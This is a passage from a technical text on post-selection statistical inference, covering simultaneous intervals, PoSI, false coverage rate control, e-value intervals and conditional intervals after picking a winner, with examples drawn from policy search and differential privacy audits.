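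Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, attribute the extra width to the interval's midpoint. A simultaneous interval is centered on the winner's inflated estimate, so it must be wide enough to reach down to the true value. With 100 tied candidates, even an analyst who knew about the tie could only reduce the half-width from 3.48 to 3.28. Perry and colleagues compared existing methods with an ideal interval of this kind, the narrowest one around the selected estimate that still reaches the promised coverage. They could compute it only because they knew the true values. In their simulation of tied candidates, with some noise added to the selection, a data fission interval was narrower on average than even this ideal. In a simulation with the lasso, the ideal was the narrowest, but no known method attains it, and the simultaneous intervals that can be computed were wider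 than a competing method's.

Width is not the whole comparison, because someone deciding whether to adopt the winner usually cares most about the lower end of the interval. With 100 tied candidates, the lower end of the Bonferroni interval is on average 0.97 standard errors below the winner's true value. For the half split it is 2.77 below. The Bonferroni interval is wider, but most of it lies above the truth. If one candidate is far ahead there is no winner's curse to absorb, and the lower ends are 3.48 and 2.77 below the truth, so splitting does better. (Some newer methods narrow the interval when the winner is clear.)

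The comparison also depends on how much worse the choice becomes when the search has only half the data. Suppose one of 100 candidates has a true value of 4 full-sample standard errors and the rest have a true value of zero:

| | All the data, Bonferroni | Half split |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the best candidate | 91% | 62% |
| Average true value of the pick | 3.66 | 2.48 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 3.48 | 2.77 |
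| Average lower end of the interval | 0.56 | −0.29 |

Here the wider interval supports the stronger claim because its candidate is better on average and the winner's estimate is slightly too high.

Simultaneous intervals also require an estimate of the true value of every candidate, whereas a search followed by a held-out test needs one only for the candidate it picked. If people judge 1,000 responses from each of 100 policies as acceptable or not, the developer needs 100,000 judgements, and the intervals extend up to about 5.5 percentage points either way. The held-out test of a single policy in the previous section needed only 1,000 judgements for a margin of 3.1 points. However, simultaneous intervals remain valid whichever candidate the developer reports. A developer who dislikes the winner can report a different candidate from the same list, as often as they want, without the fresh held-out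 data that splitting would require.

### PoSI: every coefficient in every model

*Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to regression, where analysts routinely try several sets of predictor variables and report one. Its method is known as PoSI, short for post-selection inference.

They first had to define the candidates, because the meaning of a regression coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model. In their example, younger people might be less likely than older people to buy a high-tech gadget, but more likely than older people with the same income. The coefficient of age measures different things in models with and without income, so PoSI treats the two as separate candidates. For a submodel $M$, meaning a subset of the $p$ available predictors, the target $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ is the coefficient of predictor $j$ in the best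 linear approximation to the average response that uses only the predictors in $M$. None of the models has to be correct. Each predictor appears in $2^{p-1}$ submodels, so there are up to $p\,2^{p-1}$ targets, which is 5,120 for ten predictors and more than ten million for twenty.

The standardized error of an estimated coefficient is

$$t_{j\cdot M} = \frac{\hat\beta_{j\cdot M} - \beta_{j\cdot M}}{\mathrm{SE}_{j\cdot M}}.$$

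All the standard errors use the same estimate of the noise variance. An estimate taken from the selected model's own residuals would itself depend on the selection. The PoSI constant $K$ is the smallest number for which

$$P\left(\max_{M}\,\max_{j \in M} |t_{j\cdot M}| \le K\right) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

and the interval for each reported coefficient is $\hat\beta_{j\cdot M} \pm K\,\mathrm{SE}_{j\cdot M}$.

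The proof takes one line. Whatever model $\hat M$ the analyst selects, the largest error among its coefficients cannot exceed the largest error among all coefficients in all submodels:

$$\max_{j\in\hat M}|t_{j\cdot\hat M}| \;\le\; \max_{M}\,\max_{j\in M}|t_{j\cdot M}|.$$

Berk and colleagues call the inequality "trivial but not immediately obvious". With probability at least $1-\alpha$, its right-hand side is at most $K$, and then every interval in the selected model is correct. PoSI therefore allows informal and post hoc selection as well as formal algorithms, as data splitting does.

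$K$ depends on the predictors' correlations and on the set of models the analyst might consider, but not on how the analyst chooses among them. For ten predictors and a known noise variance, the value of $K$ for 95% coverage lies between 2.80, when the predictors are uncorrelated, and 4.28. A Bonferroni correction for all 5,120 coefficients would give 4.42. An analyst can lower $K$ by limiting the models before looking at the response, for example to those with at most three predictors. A computer can find $K$ by simulation for up to about 20 predictors. For more predictors, Berk and colleagues rely on upper bounds.

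How fast $K$ grows with $p$ depends on the correlations between the predictors. When they are uncorrelated, adjusting for one does not change the coefficient of another, so there are only $p$ distinct targets and $K$ grows like $\sqrt{2\ln p}$.

In other designs $K$ grows far faster, like $\sqrt p$. Berk and colleagues show this with one predictor of interest and $p-1$ controls. The controls are uncorrelated with each other, but each is slightly correlated with the predictor of interest, and together they almost determine it. Adjusting for a control removes its share of the noise from the estimate. A search can therefore leave out only the controls whose noise pushes the estimate upwards, roughly a quarter of them, so that their noise adds up instead of canceling. $K$ then grows like $0.636\sqrt p$. With 10,000 predictors it is about 64, compared with 4.6 for uncorrelated predictors. Berk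 and colleagues also prove that $K$ never grows faster than $0.866\sqrt p$ when there are no more predictors than observations.

### A selection rule that needs the full width

PoSI's guarantee holds for every possible selection rule, although the analyst uses only one, and most rules would need a smaller constant than $K$. But Berk and colleagues describe a rule that needs the full $K$, which they call "Single Predictor Adjusted Regression" (SPAR). It computes the ordinary t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, for every coefficient in every submodel, and selects the submodel containing the largest one in absolute value. They describe this as significance hunting.

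To see why SPAR needs the full constant $K$, suppose none of the predictors has any effect. Every target $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ is then zero, so each ordinary t-statistic equals the standardized error $t_{j\cdot M}$. SPAR picks the largest t-statistic, so it also picks the coefficient with the largest error. Its interval misses exactly when that error exceeds $K$, which happens 5% of the time by the definition of $K$. With any smaller constant, it would miss more often.

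SPAR scores every candidate and returns the one with the highest score, so PoSI is calibrated to an optimizer. The usual complaint that PoSI intervals are too wide applies to human analysts who search less thoroughly. Simultaneous bounds are likewise calibrated to picking the largest of several estimates. With 100 tied, independent candidates, the lower bounds $X_i - 3.28$ have 95% simultaneous coverage, and the bound for the winner also covers the winner's true value exactly 95% of the time.

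Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2020) note in *Valid Post-Selection Inference in Model-Free Linear Regression* that significance hunting is the worst case only when all the true coefficients are zero. If some effects are real, a large t-statistic partly reflects a large effect rather than a large error, and coverage rises above 95%. In the example with 100 candidates, if one is so far ahead that it is always selected, the lower bound covers its true value more than 99.9% of the time.

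Whatever the true values are, the worst selection rule is one that reports an incorrect interval whenever there is one. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the true values. Under it, the reported interval is correct only when all the intervals are, so its coverage equals simultaneous coverage. Intervals therefore have unconditional coverage under every selection rule if and only if they have simultaneous coverage. An analyst who knows nothing about the selection rule cannot safely use intervals narrower than simultaneous coverage requires. Kuchibhotla and colleagues prove the equivalence without using anything specific to regression, and *Inference post region selection* (2025) uses the same kind of adversarial rule for a problem where the analyst selects regions rather than variables.

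*Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* (2026) extends the argument to selection rules that use any additional data, even data related to the noise in the estimates. An optimizer could use a proxy reward, an earlier experiment and random numbers without weakening the guarantee, although the coverage is still unconditional.

### Dropping the normal errors

Berk and colleagues assumed normal errors with equal variance and predictors whose values are fixed in advance. Real data often break these assumptions, and two later papers relax them.

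Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger (2016), in *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection*, keep the form of the PoSI interval but estimate the correlations between the errors from the data, or replace $K$ with an upper bound. When every available model is wrong, the usual variance estimates can't separate noise from the model's misfit, so the method uses estimates that tend to be too high. It also handles yes-or-no outcomes. The guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows, with the number of models held fixed. In their simulations, the intervals were often shorter than those of competing methods designed for one selection rule.

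Kuchibhotla and colleagues took a different route in their 2020 paper, which avoids searching through all the submodels. Least squares computes every coefficient in every submodel from the same averages: the average product of each predictor with the response, and the average product of each pair of predictors (including each predictor with itself). For ten predictors there are only 65 of these averages, compared with 5,120 coefficients. If all the averages are accurate, so are all the coefficients. In symbols, every submodel satisfies

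$$\left\|\hat\Sigma_M(\hat\beta_M - \beta_M)\right\|_\infty \le D_{XY} + D_{XX}\,\|\beta_M\|_1.$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_M$ is the matrix of average products among the predictors in $M$, $D_{XY}$ is the largest error in the averages that involve the response, and $D_{XX}$ is the largest error in the averages that involve only predictors. On the left, $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry, and on the right, $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. The inequality follows from algebra alone, so it holds in every dataset. The only statistical step is to find upper limits that hold jointly for $D_{XY}$ and $D_{XX}$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The bootstrap does this approximately in large samples.

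The computing time grows with the square of $p$ instead of exponentially, and there can be more predictors than observations. However, the method gives each model a joint region shaped like a slanted box. To get a separate interval for each coefficient, an analyst has to enclose that region in a box aligned with the coefficient axes, which can be much larger. In simulations with 200 observations and 15 predictors, the slanted regions had smaller volumes than PoSI's, and their coverage was close to 95%.

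### Searching for the highest lower bound

Simultaneous bounds also work for the search from the first section that maximizes a lower confidence bound instead of an estimate. With 100 equal candidates, the one-sided Bonferroni bound is $X_i - 3.29$, and the highest of these is above the true value in only 4.9% of datasets, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary bound. All the bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, so the highest one also holds with at least that probability.

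This form of selection is common in audits of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model's behavior. A privacy parameter measures this effect, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. To test the guarantee, an auditor trains many models, some with a particular record and some without, and computes a score for each that should be higher if the record was in the training data. The auditor guesses that the record was present whenever the score exceeds some threshold. More accurate guesses raise the lower bound on the privacy parameter. If the bound exceeds the promised limit, the guarantee is broken.

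Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors try several thresholds and report whichever gives the highest lower bound, without correction. The mistake went unnoticed because most audits are loose, so even an inflated bound usually stayed under the theoretical limit. When they reanalyzed earlier audits, the uncorrected bounds exceeded that limit up to four times more often than the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller.

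One of their corrections is Bonferroni. The auditor fixes a grid of $m$ thresholds before looking at the scores. For each threshold, the auditor computes upper limits on the false positive and false negative rates, each with an allowed error of $\alpha/(2m)$. The two limits together give a lower bound on the privacy parameter. They are computed from the exact binomial distribution, which avoids the problem with the normal approximation in the far tails. The auditor can then report the highest lower bound on the grid.

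### The list of candidates comes first

The guarantee holds for any rule for choosing from the list, but the list itself must not depend on the data. Kuchibhotla and colleagues give the example of an analyst who starts with a set of predictors, looks at the data, and then decides to try products of predictors as well. To keep the guarantee, the analyst would have had to include the products in the list from the start.

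An optimizer that creates new candidates during the search can easily break this condition. Suppose a developer scores 100 prompts on a fixed dataset, has a program write 100 variations of the best one, scores those on the same data, and reports the overall winner. The search has scored 200 prompts, for which the Bonferroni multiplier is 3.66. But a different winner in the first round would have led to different variations, so the developer has to count every prompt the search could have reached, including those never written. If the program's variations of each prompt are fixed in advance, there are $100 + 100 \times 100 = 10{,}100$ such prompts, and the correct multiplier is 4.57. Counting them is possible here because the program is simple and stops after one extra round.

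### When there are infinitely many candidates

Bonferroni is useless for an infinite list, because each candidate's share of the allowed error would be zero. The largest-error version still works. It needs a number $K$ that the largest standardized error over the whole class of candidates $\mathcal C$ rarely exceeds:

$$P\left(\sup_{i \in \mathcal C} \frac{|\xi_i|}{\sigma_i} \le K\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

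Such a number can exist because similar candidates have similar errors. An infinite class may contain only a limited number of candidates whose errors differ much from one another, and a measure of their variety replaces the count $m$.

Privacy audits provide a simple example, since a threshold can be any real number. For one record and $n$ independently trained models, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error at all thresholds at once. With probability at least $1-\alpha/2$, the true false positive rate exceeds the observed rate by at most

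$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

at every threshold. For 1,000 models and $\alpha = 0.05$ this is 4.3 percentage points. If the observed rate is 50%, an auditor who fixed a single threshold in advance would need a margin of about 3.1 points, and one who used Bonferroni on a grid of 100 thresholds would need 5.5. Covering infinitely many thresholds is therefore cheaper here than covering 100 of them by Bonferroni, which ignores how similar neighboring thresholds are.

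The drawback is that the margin is the same whatever the observed rate. If that rate is 1%, a single fixed threshold needs a margin of only about 0.8 points, so 4.3 is far too wide. Dorseuil and colleagues call the resulting bounds unusable at very low rates. The inequality also requires independent scores, so it doesn't apply to audits that save compute by inserting many test records into a single training run, where all the scores come from the same model.

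A second example is Scheffé's method, which covers every weighted combination of $d$ estimates. If a policy chooses among ten responses to an input, its value for that input is the average of the ten true rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The estimated values of infinitely many policies therefore depend on only ten noisy estimates. If these estimates have independent normal noise with known standard errors, the largest standardized error over all weightings is at most the length of the vector of ten standardized noise terms. The squared length of this vector has a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and its 95th percentile gives $K = \sqrt{18.3} = 4.28$. The upper limit for PoSI with ten predictors comes from the same argument, since every regression coefficient is a weighted combination of the same underlying data.

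The intervals need no further widening however finely an optimizer adjusts the ten probabilities, even if it maximizes the lower bound. But Scheffé's constant grows like $\sqrt d$. With 10,000 possible responses it is about 101, while a test of only the selected policy on fresh data would still use 1.96.

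## False coverage rate control

Simultaneous intervals guard against even one mistake anywhere on the list. An analyst who reports 50 intervals may not need that much protection and may accept a few wrong ones. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False Discovery Rate–Adjusted Multiple Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, proposed a guarantee for this situation. Let $R$ be the number of intervals the analyst reports and $V$ the number of those that miss their true values. The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected share of misses,

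$$\text{FCR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where the maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the analyst reports nothing.

### Settling for an average

Benjamini and Yekutieli settled for this average because no method can guarantee conditional coverage under every selection rule. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, illustrate the problem with a scientist who tests several vaccines and reports an interval only if it lies entirely above zero. If no vaccine works, every reported interval is wrong, so conditional coverage is 0%. Wider intervals would be reported less often, but every reported one would still be wrong. The scientist can still limit the chance that an interval is both reported and wrong, since that is never more than the chance that it is wrong.

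Benjamini and Yekutieli simulated 200 parameters that all had the same true value, with unit noise, and reported the ordinary 95% interval for a parameter only when that interval excluded zero. The second column of the table gives the coverage of the reported intervals, and the third gives the corresponding FCR. The last column is for a stricter rule, under which a parameter is reported only if its Bonferroni interval excludes zero, but still with the ordinary 95% interval.

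| True value | Coverage of the reported intervals | FCR | FCR with Bonferroni selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 54% |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 52% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Intervals still need correcting when the rule for what to report is strict. To pass the Bonferroni rule, an estimate has to be more than 3.66 from zero. If the true value is 1, an estimate that passes is more than 2.66 too high (or, very rarely, far too low), so an interval that extends only 1.96 either way never contains the true value. The FCR is 54% instead of 100% only because 46% of datasets produce no report and count as zero. In the first row, all the reported intervals are wrong too, but the FCR is 5% because 95% of datasets produce no report.

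### The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure

To keep the FCR at or below a chosen level $q$, the analyst first selects $R$ of the $m$ candidates and then gives each of them an interval at level

$$1 - \frac{qR}{m}.$$

With 10 candidates selected from 200 and $q = 5\%$, the confidence level is 99.75% and the interval is $X_i \pm 3.02$. Suppose all 200 true values are zero and the rule selects estimates more than 1.96 from zero, so that about ten pass by chance. The interval misses zero only if the estimate is more than 3.02 from zero, which has probability 0.25%. Since an estimate has a 5% probability of being selected, the probability that a selected estimate's interval misses zero is $0.25/5$, or 5%, which equals $q$.

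In a larger example from Yekutieli (2008), *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, ordinary 95% intervals covered 95,089 of 100,000 parameters, but only 610 of the 932 selected parameters. The adjustment cut the non-coverage rate among those 932 from about 35% to about 5%.

The proof is easiest when the analyst decides in advance to report exactly $r$ candidates. Each interval then misses with probability at most $qr/m$, so

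$$\text{FCR} = E\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in S}\mathbf 1\{C_i \text{ misses}\}\right] \le \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^m P(C_i \text{ misses}) \le \frac{1}{r}\cdot m \cdot \frac{qr}{m} = q,$$

where $S$ is now the set of reported candidates and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the event in braces happens and 0 otherwise. This requires no assumption about the selection rule or about how the estimates depend on each other.

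The number of candidates reported, $R$, usually depends on the data, and so does the width of each interval. For independent estimates, the procedure still keeps the FCR at or below $q$ if changing a candidate's own estimate cannot change $R$ while that candidate remains reported. A fixed threshold meets this condition. Given the other estimates, $R$ is then fixed whenever candidate $i$ is reported, so candidate $i$ adds at most $(1/R)(qR/m) = q/m$ to the FCR, and the $m$ candidates together add at most $q$.

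For other rules, the analyst has to replace $R$ for each candidate $i$ by the smallest number of candidates that the rule could have reported, including $i$, if $i$'s estimate had changed and the others had stayed the same. This number can be much smaller than $R$. Suppose an analyst reports every candidate within one standard error of the winner, and seven qualify. Any one of the seven would have been reported alone if its estimate had been high enough, so the number is 1 for each, and all seven get Bonferroni intervals.

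Finding that smallest number requires knowing what the analyst would have reported on data that never occurred. As Xu and colleagues point out, a scientist may develop the selection plan while exploring the data, or a manager may decide what to report. If the rule is unknown, or the estimates may depend on each other in any way, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide the allowed error by a further factor,

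$$\ell_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m,$$

which grows like the logarithm of $m$. It is about 5.9 for 200 candidates and 14.4 for a million. (Independence and some forms of positive dependence avoid the penalty if the rule is known.) For 10 candidates out of 200, it widens the interval from $\pm 3.02$ to $\pm 3.52$.

Even when a procedure keeps the FCR below its limit, reports with no intervals can make the result look better than it is. Frostig, Benjamini and Heller (2024), in *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals*, therefore also measured a marginal version of the rate, the expected number of wrong intervals divided by the expected number reported, which empty reports cannot lower. In their simulations, the Benjamini–Yekutieli intervals always kept the FCR below its limit, but the marginal rate could be well above that limit when real effects were few or weak.

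### Correcting only one end

Benjamini–Yekutieli intervals extend equally far above and below the estimate, although a search for high values produces estimates that are too high. In *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, Frostig and Benjamini (2025) propose an asymmetric interval for candidates selected by passing a threshold in one direction. It resembles the Benjamini–Yekutieli interval at the end nearer the threshold and the ordinary interval at the other end. For an estimate of 3.5 among 10 selected from 200, the interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 5.5 instead of 0.5 to 6.5, so its midpoint is about 3.0 instead of 3.5.

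The upper end can stay where it was because it fails only when the estimate is far too low, and requiring an estimate to exceed a minimum threshold makes that less likely. Frostig and Benjamini prove that their intervals control the FCR for independent estimates and provide evidence from simulations for dependent ones. The shorter intervals don't help a reader who wants to know how bad the selected candidate might be, because the lower end is where it was before.

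### Intervals from e-values

Xu and colleagues removed the conditions on dependence and on the selection rule by restricting the type of interval. Their method, e-BY, uses the e-values discussed earlier with repeated data splitting. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain an e-value as the payoff of a bet against a hypothesis. The bet costs 1 and, if the hypothesis is true, pays back at most 1 on average. The name is only a few years old, according to Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025), but statisticians have long used likelihood ratios, which are e-values for testing a single distribution.

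To build an interval for candidate $i$, the analyst sets up one such bet for every value $t$ that $\theta_i$ might have. Let $E_i(t)$ be the e-value for the hypothesis that $\theta_i = t$. The e-confidence interval at level $1-a$ keeps the values that the evidence has not ruled out:

$$C_i(a) = \{t : E_i(t) < 1/a\}.$$

It misses exactly when $E_i(\theta_i) \ge 1/a$. The rest of the argument uses one inequality, which holds for any nonnegative $E$:

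$$\mathbf 1\{E \ge 1/a\} \le aE.$$

If $E$ is below $1/a$, the left side is 0. Otherwise the left side is 1, and $aE$ is at least 1. Taking averages shows that a single interval misses with probability at most $a$.

The e-BY procedure gives each reported candidate an e-confidence interval at level $1 - qR/m$, the same level as in the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure without the penalty. With $a = qR/m$, the inequality gives

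$$\text{FCR} = E\left[\frac{1}{\max(R,1)}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\left\{E_i(\theta_i) \ge \frac{m}{qR}\right\}\right] \le E\left[\sum_{i \in S}\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{qR}{m}\,E_i(\theta_i)\right] \le \frac{q}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m E[E_i(\theta_i)] \le q.$$

$R$ cancels in the second step, so it no longer matters how the data determined it. The third step adds the candidates that the analyst did not report, which cannot decrease the sum because e-values are never negative. The average of this larger sum is the sum of the separate averages, each at most 1, however the terms depend on each other. The proof therefore needs no assumption about dependence or the selection rule.

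The same cancellation lets the analyst choose $q$ after seeing the data. The FCR then has no fixed target level, but the share of wrong intervals divided by the chosen $q$ still averages at most 1. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) places this result within broader work on data-dependent error levels.

### The price of an e-confidence interval

For a normal estimate with unit noise, a standard e-value is

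$$E_i(t) = \tfrac12\left(e^{\lambda(X_i-t)} + e^{-\lambda(X_i-t)}\right)e^{-\lambda^2/2},$$

where the analyst fixes $\lambda$ before seeing the data. Even with the best $\lambda$ for a given level $1-a$, the interval extends about $\sqrt{2\ln(2/a)}$ either way. At 95% this is 2.72, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval. The table gives half-widths for 200 candidates with $q = 5\%$. A Bonferroni interval has a half-width of 3.66 in every row.

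| Candidates reported | Benjamini–Yekutieli, no penalty | Benjamini–Yekutieli with penalty | e-BY with this e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 | 4.09 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 3.02 | 3.52 | 3.66 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.86 | 2.96 |
| 200 | 1.96 | 2.63 | 2.72 |

With ten candidates reported, the e-BY intervals here are as wide as Bonferroni intervals, which also guarantee that all 200 are right at once. The logarithmic penalty makes intervals wider than e-BY's only on longer lists. With a million candidates and the same 5% reported, the penalized interval extends 3.76 either way, while the e-BY interval still extends 3.66. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that e-confidence intervals are not the tightest in such settings. They also give a conversion from ordinary intervals to e-confidence intervals that makes e-BY reproduce the penalized column exactly, so an analyst who uses it never gets wider intervals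 than the penalized ones.

The method is useful when the usual intervals already come from e-values. One example is intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each measurement lies between known limits. Another is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated probability, so the analyst can stop collecting data at any time.

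### Simulations and the Twitter experiments

In their first simulation, Xu and colleagues estimated the means of bounded variables, reported those with p-values below 0.1, and set the FCR limit to 10%. The e-BY intervals were nearly as narrow as the unpenalized Benjamini–Yekutieli intervals, which were valid here because the data were independent and the selection rule was known. The penalized intervals were much wider. Under the formulas they used, e-BY intervals are 1.6% wider than the unpenalized ones when an analyst reports 100 of 1,000 candidates, while the penalized intervals are 17% wider.

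A second simulation resembles a search that drops poor candidates early and runs promising ones longer. Each experiment's running e-value against the hypothesis of no effect starts at 1. In the first stage, an experiment runs until its e-value reaches 2, which makes it promising, or 0, which ends it. Each promising experiment then runs until its e-value reaches $m/(qR)$ or 0, where $R$ is the number of promising experiments. The true effects are slightly below zero, so any interval entirely above zero is wrong.

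In this design, the FCR of e-BY rises to about its bound, $q$. With 1,000 experiments and $q = 5\%$, about 500 pass the first stage by chance, so the target for the second is $1000/(0.05 \times 500) = 40$. A fair bet that starts at 2 and ends at either 40 or 0 reaches 40 with probability $2/40$, or 5%. About 5% of the reported intervals are therefore wrong, so a lower rate cannot be guaranteed in general. In the simulations, with 10 to 1,000 experiments, the FCR of e-BY approached 5% as the true effects approached zero. The penalized method had an FCR of almost zero, but its lower bounds were far lower. The unpenalized method also stayed below 5%, though this was not guaranteed, because the stopping point of each experiment depended on how many others looked promising.

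Xu and colleagues also reanalyzed 263 Twitter experiments, each of which compared two versions of the product on 15 measures of user behavior, giving 30 parameters per experiment when the versions are counted separately. The measures depend on each other in complicated ways because they come from the same users. The selection rule was a simplified form of the criteria one Twitter team used to decide whether to release a new version. With an FCR limit of 10%, e-BY justified a release in 127 experiments, and the older penalized Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure did so in 122. In those 122, e-BY took 1.2 days on average and the older procedure took 1.5. The gain in decisions is modest, and because the true effects are unknown, the comparison cannot show how many of the reported intervals were wrong.

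### One winner out of many

An optimizer usually returns one candidate. With $R = 1$, the share of wrong intervals is either 0 or 1, so the FCR is simply the chance that the winner's interval is wrong, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli level is

$$1 - \frac{q \cdot 1}{m} = 1 - \frac{q}{m}.$$

This is the level of a Bonferroni interval, so controlling the FCR does not shorten the interval for someone who reports a single winner. For the best of a million policies, the interval still extends 5.45 standard errors in each direction. Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, note that the FCR and the stricter error rates coincide when there is only one result to report. Weinstein and Yekutieli (2014), in *Selective Sign-Determining Multiple Confidence Intervals with FCR Control*, call it trivial that intervals at level $1 - q/m$ keep the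 FCR below $q$, however many the analyst reports.

e-BY's freedom from assumptions is no advantage here either, because Bonferroni intervals already allow any selection rule and any dependence. With normal noise and 200 candidates, switching to e-BY would widen the winner's interval from 3.66 to 4.24. Xu and colleagues describe a weighted version that narrows the intervals for some candidates, such as a drug's dangerous side effects, and widens them for others, such as its mild ones. But the basic form requires the analyst to set the weights before knowing which candidate will win.

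With independent estimates, the one-sided correction helps a little. To be selected, a candidate must exceed a threshold set by the other estimates, so the upper end of its interval can return to 1.96 above the estimate, while the lower end stays at the Bonferroni distance.

### Padding the report

The Benjamini–Yekutieli confidence level falls as the analyst reports more candidates, so the intervals get narrower. If the analyst reports all $m$ candidates, the level is $1-q$ and the intervals need no correction. Goeman and Solari call the FCR paradoxical because an analyst who wants narrow intervals has an incentive to report as many candidates as possible.

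An optimizer, or a developer with a favorite candidate, could exploit this. Suppose a search covers 100 new policies that are all equally good, and the developer also has 100 older policies that are clearly worse. All 200 estimates have independent unit noise. The developer reports the best-looking new policy together with all the old ones, so $R = 101$ in every dataset and the guarantee holds without any penalty. With $q = 5\%$, the level is

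$$1 - 0.05 \times \frac{101}{200} = 97.475\%,$$

and the intervals extend 2.24 either way. Each old policy's interval is wrong 2.525% of the time. The new policy has the luckiest noise of 100, and its interval is right only if that noise is below 2.24, which has probability $0.987375^{100}$, or about 28%. The FCR is therefore

$$\frac{100 \times 0.02525 + 0.72}{101} \approx 3.2\%.$$

The report's FCR is well below the 5% limit, but the interval for the only policy anyone might adopt misses the true value 72% of the time. If the developer had reported that policy alone, its interval would have extended 3.66 in either direction and contained the true value about 99% of the time. With 10,000 policies of each kind, the padded report would have an FCR of about 2.5%, and the winner's interval would almost never contain the true value.

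If the developer always reports $R$ intervals and the FCR is at most $q$, any particular interval can be wrong with probability up to $qR$. At $q = 5\%$, the developer can therefore report an interval that is always wrong and still control the FCR by adding 19 intervals that are always right.

A reader who acts on the highest of ten results makes a second selection that the intervals do not take into account, even when the list is honestly reported. Morrison and Simon (2017), in *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems*, describe researchers who publish FCR intervals for their top ten estimates but can follow up only five. They have to compute new, wider intervals for those five. If the ten came from 200 candidates, the half-width rises from 3.02 to 3.23, or to 3.66 if they follow up only the best one. The correction depends on the number of original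 candidates, so a reader who doesn't know that number cannot make it.

Morrison and Simon also show which intervals tend to miss the true value. They simulated 1,000 independent estimates and built intervals for the most extreme 10%, using two existing methods that control the FCR. Both methods had the right coverage on average because their intervals covered the true value too rarely for the highest-ranked estimates and too often for the more moderate ones. An optimizer always picks the highest-ranked estimate, so its choice is among those covered too rarely.

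Morrison and Simon's alternative, rank conditional coverage, requires the interval at each rank to contain the true value with the stated probability over repeated experiments. For rules that report the top estimates in the same ranking, this implies FCR control, and a reader who follows up only the first five can keep the original intervals. Morrison and Simon simulate new datasets from the fitted values, or resample the original data, to estimate how much the estimate at each rank tends to exceed its true value. Because this uses estimates in place of the true values, the guarantee is approximate. In their simulations, coverage fell short for some ranks when most but not all true values were zero.

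Goeman and Solari would accept intervals that control only the FCR if the analyst does not choose which candidates to report, and if uncorrected intervals would have been acceptable for a list fixed in advance. These conditions could hold for a company that releases every feature its selection rule approves, where one bad estimate among twenty reduces the total benefit by about a twentieth, but they do not hold for a search whose user keeps only the top result.

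## Conditional inference after the lasso and after picking a maximum

An FCR guarantee is an average over a list, so it implies little about coverage for the top candidate. Conditional inference aims for coverage conditional on that candidate winning, so it compares the candidate's estimate only with datasets in which the same candidate would also have won. The width of its intervals depends on how narrowly the candidate won, which is why full conditional inference gave intervals of such uneven width in the regression-tree simulation.

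### A normal distribution with its lower part cut off

Suppose the estimates are independent with unit noise, candidate $i$ has won, and the runner-up has an estimate of $l$. If the other estimates stay as they are, candidate $i$ wins exactly when $X_i > l$. Among the datasets where it wins, $X_i$ therefore follows a truncated normal distribution: the usual bell curve around $\theta_i$, with everything below $l$ removed and the rest scaled up so that its total probability is 1. The chance that a winner scores $x$ or more is

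$$P_\theta(X_i \ge x \mid X_i > l) = \frac{1-\Phi(x-\theta)}{1-\Phi(l-\theta)}.$$

Neufeld and colleagues explain that the calculation has to hold $l$ fixed because the distribution of $l$ depends on the unknown true values of the other candidates. The guarantee still holds, because an interval with 95% coverage for every value of $l$ also has 95% coverage averaged over those values.

The probability in the formula rises with $\theta$, and the 95% interval contains every $\theta$ for which it lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. Below the lower end, the observed estimate would be surprisingly high even for a winner. For a winning estimate of 3, the ordinary interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96, and the conditional one depends on the runner-up:

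| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's lead | 95% conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.63 to 4.96 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.93 to 4.93 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 to 4.8 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | −15.5 to 4.5 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | −33.9 to 4.0 |

The lower end falls so far because conditioning on the win discards the best evidence against very low true values, which is that a candidate with such a value would almost certainly not have won. A candidate with a true value of −15 would practically never score above 2.8, but if it did, its lead would average only about 0.06. A lead of 0.2 would then have a probability of almost 3%, so the interval cannot exclude −15. A lead of 2 would be practically impossible.

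For small leads, the lower end of the interval is roughly $l - 3.7/d$, where $d$ is the lead and 3.7 is the natural logarithm of $1/0.025$. Halving the lead therefore doubles the distance from $l$ to the lower end. If the lead is below about 0.03, the whole interval lies below the winner's estimate.

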